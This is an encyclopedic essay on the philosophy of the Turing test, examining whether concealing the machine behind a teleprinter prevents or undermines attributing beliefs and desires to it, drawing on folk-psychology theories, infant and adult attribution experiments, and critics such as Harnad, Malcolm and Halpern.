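# Whether Hiding a Machine Behind a Text Channel Blocks the Attribution of Mental States

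## The hidden machine in Turing's test

The Turing test judges a machine by its conversation. A person exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it ever since, partly over the effect of hiding the machine. The judge cannot see or hear the machine, or watch it do anything. Critics hold that this removes what people rely on when they attribute beliefs, desires and understanding to one another, while defenders hold that it only removes prejudice.

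### The 1950 game

Turing began with a party game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), of either sex, sits in another. The interrogator knows the pair only as X and Y, and must work out from their answers to questions which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. He might, for example, answer a question about his hair by saying that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does not help, since the man can write the same thing.

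Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. Later in the paper a man plays B, and *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) takes such changes of players as a sign that Turing was describing a thought experiment rather than a laboratory protocol. Most retellings drop the man and the woman. Shieber (2004), introducing a collection of papers on the test, puts the human, the machine and the interrogator in three separate rooms, with a courier carrying typewritten notes between them. The interrogator is the judge in all these versions. Turing calls the players who answer "witnesses".

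Turing wants the answers written, or better still typed, so that tones of voice don't help the judge. His ideal is a teleprinter, a keyboard and printer wired to a second set, so that words typed in one room print out in the other. This text channel carries characters and their timing. In one of his specimen exchanges, the witness is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds, and gives 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but some pages later he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because the judge could otherwise identify it by its accuracy. In another specimen, the judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. Witnesses may brag as much as they like about their charms, strength or heroism, but the judge may not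 ask for a practical demonstration.

Turing claims that hiding the machine behind a text channel has the advantage of separating, fairly sharply, a person's physical abilities from their intellectual ones. Nobody in his day could make convincing human skin, and even if somebody could, he saw little point in putting it on a thinking machine. He did not want to penalise the machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Shieber points out that a glance would reveal which witness is the machine, but on grounds irrelevant to intelligence.

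The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agrees that looks should be excluded but objects to where Turing draws the line. In *The Annotation Game* (2008), a passage-by-passage commentary on Turing's paper, he points out that the teleprinter hides a witness's appearance and also everything the witness can do except type. For example, it hides a person's ability to go and check whether the moon is out, which has little to do with looks.

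Turing also admits that the game is weighted against the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might likewise lose even if it does something that deserves to be called thinking, but in a way quite unlike ours. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one" but answers that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play the game well. Failing the game therefore proves little about whether a machine thinks, though success counts in its favour.

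### Two forecasts

Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning, and so would mistake it for the human at least three times in ten. Blind guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

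Many later writers have taken these figures for the pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the test from Turing's forecast and treats the percentage, the duration and the number of exchanges as adjustable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Turing never fixed a length for the game. In 1952 he predicted that no machine would pass the unrestricted version for at least a hundred years. Harnad objects to the figures because counting mistaken judges looks to him like the Gallup poll that Turing, at the start of his paper, dismissed as an absurd way to find out what "thinking" means. He would instead require a machine that nobody could tell from a person over a lifetime of correspondence.

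Turing also made a second forecast, which readers quote less carefully than the 70 per cent one. He thought that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Unlike the 70 per cent forecast, which concerns mistaking a machine for a human, this one concerns people who know they are talking about a machine, have no teleprinter in the way, and still say that it thinks.

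### The polite convention

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing read this as a denial that his test was valid. He argued that, in its extreme form, this view implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, and that the only way to know another man thinks is to be that man. Turing conceded that this may be the most logical position, but he thought it made conversation difficult, since A will believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the reverse. To avoid arguing about this forever, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

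Turing argues from parity. Nobody has direct access to anyone else's thoughts, yet everybody credits other people with thoughts, so it would be arbitrary to demand more of a machine that talks as well as people do. Turing expected Jefferson to accept the game rather than choose solipsism, the view that one can be sure of no mind but one's own.

To show what the game could reveal, Turing compares it to a viva voce, an oral examination, which he describes as the same game without player B. Examiners use it to discover whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the candidate's sonnet. The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one.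 When the examiner brings up Mr Pickwick and Christmas, which is a winter's day, the candidate replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubts that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up as "an easy contrivance", a phrase he takes to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

The viva is a good example of how much conversation can reveal, but a weaker defence of hiding the machine. In an ordinary viva, the examiner sits across the table from the candidate, knows the candidate is human, and is unsure only whether the candidate understands the poem. The polite convention that everyone thinks has the same limitation. People extend it to one another already knowing that they are people, and the dispute is over whether to extend it to whatever is at the other end of the wire.

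### Attributing a mind and having reason to

An intentional state is a mental state that is about something, such as a belief that the bridge is closed, a desire for tea, or an intention to telephone tomorrow. ("Intentional" is a technical term here and does not mean "deliberate".) A book is about its subject too, but only because readers interpret it that way, so it does not count as an intentional state. *There is Only One Mind/Body Problem* contrasts this borrowed aboutness with the kind that mental states have in their own right.

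Attribution is taking someone or something to have a mental state, rightly or wrongly. Warrant is good reason for an attribution. A driver who says the car doesn't want to start makes an attribution of sorts, but without warrant. Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, calls it obvious that a machine's acting just like a person is evidence that it has a person's mental capacities, "though, perhaps, defeasible evidence". Evidence is defeasible when further information, called a defeater, could cancel its force. A passenger who hears a voice apologise from the dashboard might believe that the speaker is sorry. Learning that the voice is a recording would be a defeater for that belief.

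Kuczynski thinks Turing meant that a machine which behaves indistinguishably from a thinker is one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets this behaviourist reading beside two others: an inductive one, on which success in the game is evidence of thought, and a response-dependent one, on which a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinker. *Noosemia* (2025) takes the test to measure only apparent intelligence, the experience that a machine's replies evoke in the reader. Hiding the machine matters most on the inductive reading, because there the judge has to infer something beyond the witness's behaviour and the judge's own reaction.

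The judge in Turing's game reports only which witness is the machine. A judge could identify the machine correctly, perhaps from its spelling, and still believe that it had understood every question. The number of misidentifications is therefore at best indirect evidence of whether judges attribute mental states to the machine, and it doesn't settle whether they would be warranted in doing so.

### What the teleprinter hides

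The veil covers five things, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different ones in mind.

- Appearance: the witness is a grey cabinet with a fan at the back.
- Bodily conduct: the witness cannot pick up a red ball when someone asks for it.
- Inner mechanism: the replies come from looking up a stored list.
- Identity: witness X is the machine.
- Origin: the clever remark about Christmas is there because a programmer composed it the week before.

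Identity is a special case because the text channel hides it only in part. The judge knows from the start that one of the two witnesses is a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses this condition because it makes passing the test much harder than fooling someone who suspects nothing.

Revealing one of the five does not reveal the rest. A photograph shows the judge the cabinet but not how the replies are produced. A label reading "machine" identifies the respondent without explaining how it works. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, imagines learning today that nine friends you have known for forty years are all man-made. You could already see their looks and conduct, so only their origin is new to you. Harnad says that none of them should lose their civil rights. The borders between the five are not always clear. Harnad wonders, for example, whether blushing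 belongs with outward performance or with inner workings.

Distinguishing these five lets us separate three questions that the phrase "the veil blocks attribution" combines. The first is whether the veil stops people from attributing mental states to the witness, which is a psychological question that experiments can investigate. The second is whether the veil removes their justification for doing so. Observing judges can't settle this, because they may attribute mental states freely without good reason. ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s, seemed intelligent to some of its users for long stretches, and few people think they were right. The third is whether lifting the veil would change the verdict.

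Lifting the veil raises the psychological question of whether people would change their minds about the machine and the separate question of whether they would be justified in doing so. The answers can differ, since people may change their minds on seeing a cabinet out of plain prejudice. Turing expected something of the sort. He remarks that listeners are seldom impressed by a description of how a machine could do some admired thing, because they think the method, being mechanical, must be "really rather base". As Harnad understands the Turing position on justification, a judge who has corresponded for a lifetime with a pen-pal who seems to understand, and then hears that the pen-pal is a computer, has learned nothing that overrules the earlier inference that the pen-pal understands. Harnad does not accept this for a machine that works by computation alone. A critic of the veil must also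 reject the position and hold that learning the pen-pal is a computer could defeat the inference.

### The objection and the letter writer

In its simplest form, the objection is that the test removes the grounds on which we attribute minds to anyone, yet invites us to attribute one to the machine. We attribute minds to people we live among and can see reaching for things, flinching, and looking where they are pointing, and a judge in the test can see none of this.

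The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that no amount of speech coming from a tree could make it even slightly probable that the tree has thoughts. *Norman Malcolm on Mind and the Human Form* (Houlgate, 2024) retells his example of an oak tree from which come the words that there is a vixen in the neighbourhood and then, on request, correct definitions of "vixen", "female" and "fox". Malcolm's reason is that a child who understands "red" looks at the red ball, points to it and fetches it, and a tree can do none of these things. Houlgate, who first replied to Malcolm in 1968, answers that one can pick a thing out in words alone ("the ball on the left"), and that puppets have the human form but do nothing intentionally.

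Malcolm's tree is an awkward model for Turing's test because his listener can see that there is no human body there. Turing's judge has only the typed text, which could be coming from a person.

The defender can use that difference, because people do credit others with minds from writing alone. After years of exchanging letters with someone we have never met or seen in a photograph, we still suppose that she has opinions, hopes and a sense of humour. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, grants that passing the teletype test may be enough to convince us that a machine has a mind, just as letters from a pen-pal we have never seen would. As it stands, the objection would seem to count against crediting the pen-pal with a mind as well.

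A critic can answer that we don't attribute a mind to a pen-pal on the basis of her letters alone. We already assume that a human wrote them, and we know what humans are like from a lifetime among them. Turing's judge cannot assume that either witness is human. It is still an open question how much of our belief in the pen-pal's mind comes from her letters and how much we assumed before reading them.

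## How people ordinarily attribute mental states to one another

A friend visiting you looks at the sky, picks up her coat and says she is leaving early to miss the rain. You take her to believe that rain is coming, to want to stay dry and to intend to go soon. If she had texted you the same words from her office, you would have attributed the same three states to her with much the same confidence. Philosophers call this everyday ability folk psychology, and psychologists more often call it mindreading or theory of mind. Accounts of how it works disagree about what you lose when you have only her text, and so about what a judge loses in Turing's test.

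### Reasoning from one's own case

John Stuart Mill gave the classic account in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). You know from your own case that certain bodily conditions lead to feelings, and that feelings lead to outward acts. In other people you can observe the bodily conditions and the acts, but not the feelings. Since their bodies are like yours, you infer that their feelings connect the two in the same way. For example, if you have looked at a black sky, thought of rain and reached for a coat, and you see your friend look at the sky and reach for hers, you suppose that she had a similar thought.

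Inferring other people's mental states from one's own means generalizing from a single case, and nobody can observe another person's mind directly to check the conclusion. According to Morton's *Folk Psychology*, philosophers regarded this argument as discredited by the 1970s.

Mill's argument from analogy also suits a text channel badly. When a friend messages you, you don't see her look at things or reach for them, but you know she has a body like yours because you have met her. Turing's judge doesn't know this about witness X. The judge can say only that X types the sort of thing the judge would type, and has no evidence of the bodily likeness that Mill put first.

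According to Morton, the argument from analogy was replaced by the view that you attribute a belief and a desire to your friend because they best explain what she does. Her belief that rain is coming and her wish to stay dry account for the glance, the coat and the sentence together. This is inference to the best explanation, which doctors also use to reach a diagnosis, and it doesn't require the other party to have a human body.

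But the explanation you choose is only the best of those you have thought of. Your friend may be bored and using the weather as an excuse, or she may have written the message yesterday and scheduled it. In Turing's test, a programmer may have stored the sentence in advance. A judge who cannot see how the replies are produced may reason well and still fail to consider the right explanation.

### Theory or simulation

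Mill's argument and inference to the best explanation are meant to justify attributing mental states to others, whereas theory-theory and simulation theory are mainly meant to describe the mental processes people use to do so.

According to theory-theory, people rely on a body of principles linking beliefs, desires and actions. One might be that people who want something and believe an action will bring it about tend to take that action unless something stops them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) compares beliefs and desires, on this view, to the unobservable causes that scientists postulate. Few people could write the principles down. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, likens this to grammar, where a speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule.

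If theory-theory is right, you lose little when you read a friend's text message instead of seeing her in person. In person, you would have to turn her glance into a description ("she has noticed the clouds") before applying any principle to it, and the message already gives you a description.

Theory-theory has more trouble explaining how we know what someone will actually do. Morton gives the example of a woman who wants a small coffee and has coins for a machine that sells only large ones. She might buy a cup and drink half, buy a cup and sell half, or wait for somebody else to buy one and offer to pay for half. All of these make sense given her beliefs and desires, yet we feel sure which she will do. Morton adds that nobody can state the supposed theory in enough detail to show when people let a stronger motive overrule a weaker one.

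Simulation theorists answer that we use our own minds as models of other people's. In an example Davies takes from the philosopher Robert Gordon, you imagine hearing footsteps in the basement, ask yourself what to do, and reach a decision without acting on it. To predict what someone else will do, you do the same after adjusting for the differences between you. Alvin Goldman, another simulation theorist, calls this running one's decision-making "off-line". You imagine facing your friend's long walk home under that sky, find yourself deciding to leave, and attribute the decision to her.

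The philosopher Jane Heal applies the idea to intellectual problems. To predict someone's answer to 120 times 13, you do the multiplication yourself. The same procedure works through a teleprinter. In Turing's specimen exchange, the witness gives an answer to a sum that is a hundred too low. A judge who works through the sum can see that the witness seems to have forgotten to carry from the tens column. The mistake looks human because the judge might have made it too.

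Goldman also says that simulation can be accurate without help from a theory only if the simulator's process is the same as the other party's, or relevantly similar, and the two start from similar states. A judge can simulate a witness as easily as a pen-pal, but cannot check whether the witness produces its words by a process like the judge's own. If people attribute mental states by simulation, then hiding the mechanism makes attribution no harder, but it conceals whether the two processes are similar enough for the attribution to be reliable.

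Experiments with children have not settled the dispute. In the best-known experiment, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out, and his mother moves it to a cupboard. Five-year-olds say Maxi will look in the box, while children of three to four tend to say the cupboard. Theory-theorists think the older children have acquired a better theory of belief, while simulation theorists think they have become better at imagining a situation unlike their own. Davies thinks both explanations are acceptable.

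Morton suspects that people combine the two methods, because simulation needs information too. To predict what a driver who hates deer more than he loves his car will do, you have to know that about him. You also have to know what he can see, and Morton thinks being able to follow another person's gaze is essential to modelling their thinking. A judge and a witness who exchange typed messages cannot follow each other's gaze, so one has to type out whatever the other needs to know about the view.

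### Seeing it in the person

The philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi argue that, face to face, we seldom have to work out what someone thinks or feels, because much of it is visible in their behaviour. For example, you see that your friend wants to leave in the way she glances at the window and half rises from her chair, and you get up to find her umbrella. On their view, understanding her consists largely in responding to her as she responds to you. They therefore think theory-theorists and simulation theorists are both wrong to start from the assumption that other people's mental states are usually hidden behind their behaviour.

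This account describes an afternoon with a friend rather well, but it covers only part of folk psychology. *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) points out that people also attribute thoughts to those who are absent, as when they lie in the dark wondering why a friend hasn't called. And although you might see impatience in a friend's glance at the window, it would be hard to see a belief that the rain will start at about six.

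On this account, a judge limited to text loses the glance, the half-rising and everything else a judge might perceive directly, but can still interact with the witness. They take turns, ask what the other meant and correct each other. When Turing's examiner asks whether a winter's day would do in the sonnet, the examiner is interacting with the candidate rather than only observing.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) makes a more basic point, about what it makes sense to say. He wrote that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, or is conscious. He meant that our words for mental states are used primarily of creatures that wince, look around and reach for things, not that resembling a human is evidence of having a mind. You may wonder what your friend believes, but you never wonder whether she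 is the kind of thing that has beliefs. Malcolm's objection to the talking oak follows the same reasoning.

Wittgenstein left open how much, and in what respects, something must resemble a living human being before we can attribute mental states to it, though he allowed for resemblance in behaviour. A critic of hiding the machine can say that witness X shows the judge no living body, while a defender can say that answering a question about rain sensibly is as characteristic of human beings as putting up an umbrella.

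### Treating something as if it had reasons

Daniel Dennett's account requires the least of whatever is at the other end of a text channel. To take the "intentional stance", you treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, you predict that your friend will have left by five. Apperly and colleagues explain that Dennett considers these attributions accurate if they successfully predict her behaviour, and does not treat them as guesses about items in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful in calculations but can't be found by taking an object apart.

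This procedure works the same way whether your friend speaks or types, and whatever she is made of. Many philosophers object to it for that reason. Theriault and Young (2014) note that people can take the stance towards a clock or a car, and speak of it as having its own agenda, while understanding that it may lack what a real mind requires. Dennett answers that the stance is worth taking only where it predicts a great deal that we could not easily predict otherwise, and with a clock it adds almost nothing. A text channel does limit the predictions a judge can check. You can find out whether your friend left before the rain, but a judge with five minutes at a teleprinter can check only predictions about what the witness types next.

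The accounts thus differ in which of the five hidden things they require.

| Account | Hidden things that matter to it |
|---|---|
| Analogy with one's own case | Appearance and bodily conduct |
| Inference to the best explanation | None to begin with, but mechanism or origin can change which explanation is best |
| Theory-theory | None, if the words describe the situation well enough |
| Simulation | Inner mechanism, which has to resemble the judge's own |
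| Direct perception and interaction | Bodily conduct |
| Wittgenstein on living human beings | Appearance and bodily conduct, though how much of each is unclear |
| Intentional stance | None, if there is enough behaviour to predict |

### How a particular thought gets chosen

Even if you assume your friend has beliefs, you still have to decide which ones, and Apperly and colleagues argue that existing theories explain very little about how people do this. In their version of the Maxi story, the chocolate starts in a blue cupboard, and nearly everyone over five says Maxi believes it is still there. But he might know that his mother always tidies food into the green cupboard. He might even believe that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. Nothing he does in the story rules this out, and no finite amount of watching would rule out every such alternative.

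Apperly and colleagues propose that people attribute thoughts to one another in three steps. First, some thoughts are impossible given the facts. Anna Karenina, for example, cannot have had opinions about smartphones. Of the remaining thoughts, a few come to mind, depending on the mindreader's history of dealings with other people. The mindreader then picks the one that seems most appropriate. On this account, a choice is good if other people, including the person whose thought it is supposed to be, would recognise it as plausible and appropriate. They call this coordination, and describe it as "asynchronous" because someone who has learned to do it can do it alone.

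A study by Yeung (2024) illustrates the effect of context. Groups of 20 young adults chose the best interpretation of a picture of two people. Given no context, 60 per cent said that the man was focused on what the woman was saying, and 20 per cent said that he was worried about news he had to give her. Another group first read that he had invited his daughter out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, and 80 per cent of them said that he was worried about the news. The groups were small, but they all saw the same picture, and a single written sentence was enough to change how most people interpreted it.

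This gives defenders of the text channel some encouragement, because much of what we seem to read in a face comes from what we already know about the situation, which we can learn from words. But the participants assumed that the sentence was true and that the man in the picture was an ordinary father. Similarly, your friend's message arrives under her name, and you know that she walks home and has never minded telling you when she is bored. Spaulding notes in *What is Mindreading?* that people sort one another into social categories quickly and without reflection, and that this affects which mental states they attribute. A judge who knows the witness only as X has to rely on assumptions about people in general.

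Such assumptions can mislead people even about one another. Apperly and colleagues tested 2,612 adolescents and adults on nine stories about social situations. Young adults of varied backgrounds had helped write the stories, and each writer decided the correct interpretation of their own. Participants did better on stories by writers who resembled them in background and in traits such as those associated with autism, though the best mindreaders depended least on this resemblance. If differences between people cause errors, a judge who unwittingly applies human assumptions to a machine may make larger ones.

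Apperly and colleagues do not claim that agreement among judges makes an attribution true. Ten judges might show that they are competent mindreaders by all concluding that witness X is worried about the rain, even if X is not worried at all.

### Which cues are enough

Experimenters have also removed human features to see when people stop attributing mental states. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) removed every human feature except movement. Their film, about two and a half minutes long, shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what had happened.

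Only one of the 34 people in Heider and Simmel's first group described the film of moving shapes almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The rest described the movements as the actions of living things, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men and a woman. Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 people to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. A third group of 44 people watched the film backwards. All but two of them still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more.

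The shapes have no faces and say nothing, so people can attribute mental states without either cue. But the shapes do move, and a text channel removes movement. It is also doubtful how seriously the women meant what they wrote, since people can describe something as angry without believing that it is. One of them joked about lovers "in the two-dimensional world", and nobody in the room thought that a piece of cardboard was angry.

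Infants aren't capable of that sort of irony. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, tested 83 twelve-month-olds and analysed the results of 80. Some sat opposite an adult stranger. The others sat opposite a brown furry object about the size of a dog, with or without eyes, nose and ears. For some infants, the object spent a minute beeping when they made a sound and flashing a light when they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed just as much, but on a schedule copied from another infant's session, regardless of what they did. The stranger or the object then turned 45 degrees to one side, and the experimenters recorded where the infant looked.

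The score was the number of looks in the direction of the turn minus the number in the wrong direction, so chance would give zero. The average was 1.62 for the stranger, 1.54 for the responsive object with a face, 1.35 for the responsive object without one, and 1.18 for the unresponsive object with a face. For the object with neither a face nor responses, it was −0.46, which did not differ reliably from chance. Since the object turned in the same way every time, the infants cannot have been following the turn alone. According to Beier and Carey (2013), the conclusion was that either a face or responsive behaviour can be sufficient on its own.

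This matters for Turing's test because a text channel hides the witness's face but still transmits its responses. The witness's replies depend on what the judge types, and that kind of dependence was enough for infants to follow the turns of a faceless, furry object. However, the infants were in the same room as the object and could see it turn, whereas the judge can't see the witness.

Infants may also follow a turn without attributing a mental state. Beier and Spelke (2012), in *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze*, cite evidence that ten-month-olds' understanding of gaze as intentional was unrelated to whether they followed it. Adults can be asked directly. Johnson (1997), in *The Attribution of Intentionality to Novel Objects*, showed 53 students the same object and asked them to describe and explain what they saw. In the responsive versions, an assistant chatted to the object.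 Mental terms, such as "looking around" or "wanted to talk", appeared in the answers of 67 per cent of those who saw the responsive object with a face, 83 per cent of those who saw the face alone, 77 per cent of those who saw responsiveness alone and 6 per cent of those who saw neither.

People attribute mental states so easily that judges' reactions are weak evidence of which machines have minds. Three-quarters of a group of students talked about what the furry object wanted, although it had only a beeper, a light and an experimenter behind a curtain. A judge's willingness to say what witness X wants is therefore little reason to believe that X wants anything.

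Both experiments treat attribution as something people either do or don't do. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) instead examined what kinds of mind people attribute. Visitors to a website compared 13 characters two at a time, among them a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot and a man in a persistent vegetative state. Each survey covered either one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, or another matter, such as which character people would rather save. From the 2,399 completed surveys, the researchers extracted two dimensions. Experience, which covers hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, accounted for 88 per cent of the variation between characters, and agency, which covers self-control, memory and planning, accounted for 8 per cent.

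Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, repeated the procedure and obtained the same two dimensions, but argued that the procedure shows how people compare characters, not how they divide up the mind. So they had each participant rate a single character, at first a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. Across four studies with more than 1,400 participants in total, the capacities fell into three groups, which the researchers named body, heart and mind. Having desires fell mainly in the body group, with hunger and pain. Holding beliefs fell in the heart group, with guilt and pride, perhaps because participants took "beliefs" to mean convictions. Remembering things and communicating with others fell in the mind group.

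A witness can demonstrate memory and communication by typing, but it can only report being hungry or in pain. A text channel therefore probably affects some attributions more than others. For example, a judge might credit X with remembering the start of the conversation but doubt that X wants anything. Neither study tested this. If the prediction is right, the question of whether the veil blocks the attribution of "a mind" is too coarse, because the veil may affect attributions of belief and desire differently.

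### Halpern's objection

Defenders of the Turing test often argue that we decide that other people think by seeing whether they answer us sensibly, and that it is only fair to treat a machine the same way. Turing did not quite say this, since his polite convention assumes that everyone thinks, even before they have said anything.

In *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (The New Atlantis, 2006), Mark Halpern attacks the account that defenders of the test give of how we attribute thought to one another. In his view, we accept any human being as a thinker "on sight and without question". We use conversation to judge how well people think, and if a human we can see talks nonsense, we conclude that they are drunk, injured or stupid. We would have to judge whether something thinks at all from its answers only if it were not human.

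In the first Loebner competition, a public Turing test held in 1991, ten judges typed to eight terminals, two of which had people behind them. One of these people, Cynthia Clay, answered questions about Shakespeare with knowledge and dry humour. Three judges took her for a computer, some of them because she knew too much. Nobody who met her in person would have made that mistake, however much she knew. The votes show that good conversation alone does not guarantee that a person will be recognised as human, but the judges were only sorting humans from machines, so it does not follow that they thought she failed to understand *Hamlet*.

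As a general account of attribution, though, Halpern's view gives appearance too much weight, because looking human is not always enough. Gray and colleagues showed respondents a picture of Gerald Schiff, the man in a vegetative state, and told them that he did not appear to communicate or move with purpose. According to Macmillan's *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, respondents credited him with some experience and very little agency. Halpern can accept this, since he allows that brain damage may deprive a person of the ability to think. But then looking human only creates a presumption that someone can think, which facts about their conduct can defeat.

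People also attribute mental states to things that don't look human. Halpern can dismiss the triangles, because he thinks people who talk of a computer "wanting" something know they are speaking figuratively. Belief in God's mind is harder to dismiss this way, because believers are not speaking figuratively. Willard and McNamara (2019) report that North Americans describe God as able to think and remember, though with few feelings such as hunger or pain. They warn that existing research covers too few cultures to show how widespread this is. The example doesn't support Halpern's opponents either, since hardly anyone concluded that God thinks after asking God questions and assessing the replies.

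The defenders' better reply is that Halpern describes a habit without justifying it. We may accept people on sight because long experience has taught us that things shaped like people talk sensibly and act for reasons. Looks would then be a convenient sign of a mind, but the underlying evidence would be conduct, including conversation. We already treat looks this way at a waxworks, where a visitor who asks a wax attendant for directions stops waiting for an answer after noticing that the figure hasn't blinked. The infants' results partly fit this reply. A stranger's human form gave no measurable advantage over a responsive object with a face, but a face without any responses also worked, so not everything the infants did depended on responsiveness.

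Even if the defenders are right about where the habit comes from, Halpern is right that we ordinarily assume a person has a mind before we interpret what they say. When your friend texts you about the rain, you already believe she has thoughts, and you use her message only to learn what she is thinking. The same goes for the pen-pal. Turing's judge has to use conversation to decide whether there is a thinker there at all, which people hardly ever need to do with one another.

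## The case for hiding the machine from its judge

The best defence of Turing's test compares the text channel to the screen that many orchestras use at auditions. Judging musicians unseen is unusual, since concert audiences watch them as well as hear them, but it is fair. The panel can still hear the playing, which is all it needs, and a violinist's sex, age or clothes cannot sway it. On this view, the text channel hides cues that would sway the judge without bearing on whether the witness thinks, and it lets the conversation through.

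### What a screen is good for

Turing worried mostly about prejudice against the machine, but a visible body could just as easily help it. In *Seeing things as people*, a thesis on how people come to see minds in things, Watt (1998) argues that a human form would bias judges towards passing a machine. He adds that likeable robots are not new, citing the Tin Man, who appeared in cinemas in 1939.

Turing knew about this bias too. In a 1948 report he described playing chess against a "paper machine", a person working out each move from written rules, and said it felt like a contest with "something alive". A screen can't remove that feeling, because it comes from the moves, but the game has another safeguard. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, points out that the judge questions a human and a machine under the same conditions. A judge who sees minds everywhere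 should therefore favour both equally over enough trials. Judges also hate being fooled. In the early Loebner contests they preferred to risk mistaking a person for a machine than the reverse, as happened to Cynthia Clay.

Of the five hidden things, this defence covers appearance best. It also covers identity, to the extent that people would mark a witness down just for being called a machine. It doesn't cover bodily conduct, because fetching the red ball on request is evidence of understanding. It doesn't cover origin either, because an orchestra's panel would want to know if the music behind the screen came from a recording. It covers inner mechanism only in part. Some people would dismiss a machine for having any mechanism at all, which is the prejudice Turing expected, but others might have a good reason to object to a particular one.

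Dennett defends the test but accepts that the screen hides some relevant evidence. He says, in a phrase that Watt quotes, that Turing's screen lets through "only a sample of what really mattered". A rich enough sample is sufficient, and French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argues that this one is very rich because it can include answers to "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing. An interrogator might ask whether a stubbed toe is more like a slammed door or a dripping tap. French holds that such questions can expose even physical differences between the witnesses.

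That helps the defender answer the objection about bodily conduct, since typed answers reveal some of what a body teaches. But it weakens the claim that the test is fair. French concludes that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as humans do, so the judge would be marking machines down for a difference the text channel was meant to hide.

### The judge's part in intelligence

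The comparison with an audition assumes that the witness either thinks or doesn't, whatever the judge concludes. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot denies that Turing assumed this. Her main evidence is the last section of his 1948 report, "Intelligence as an emotional concept". There Turing says that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or see little plan behind it, we are hardly tempted to think it intelligent. So one person may consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not.

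Turing then described an experiment that Proudfoot identifies, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, as the first version of the imitation game. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a paper machine. C sits in a separate room, plays against either A or the machine, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had done something like this.

Turing gave another version on BBC radio in 1952. A jury puts questions to a hidden machine, and a considerable proportion of the jurors must be "taken in by the pretence". He stipulated that the jurors should not be experts about machines. His 1948 report suggests why, since an expert is likely to have found out the rules the machine follows.

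Proudfoot takes "emotional concept" to mean what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept. The usual example is red. On a response-dependent account, something is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. She reads Turing as saying that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average judge in an unrestricted imitation game. "Unrestricted" means the judge may bring up almost any topic. "In the actual world" rules out imaginary machines that nobody could build, such as one with a stored reply for every possible conversation. Appearing intelligent in the game is sufficient for intelligence but, as Turing allowed, not necessary.

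On this view, hiding the machine behind a text channel would set up the right conditions for judging it, just as you take a curtain to the window to see whether it is red. Daylight conceals how the curtain would look under a green lamp, but nobody objects to that. Proudfoot thinks this purpose explains the design of the game, which puzzles people who read it as a plain test of behaviour. If Turing had only wanted to know what the machine could do, he could have given it a series of tasks, without a second witness, a screen or deception.

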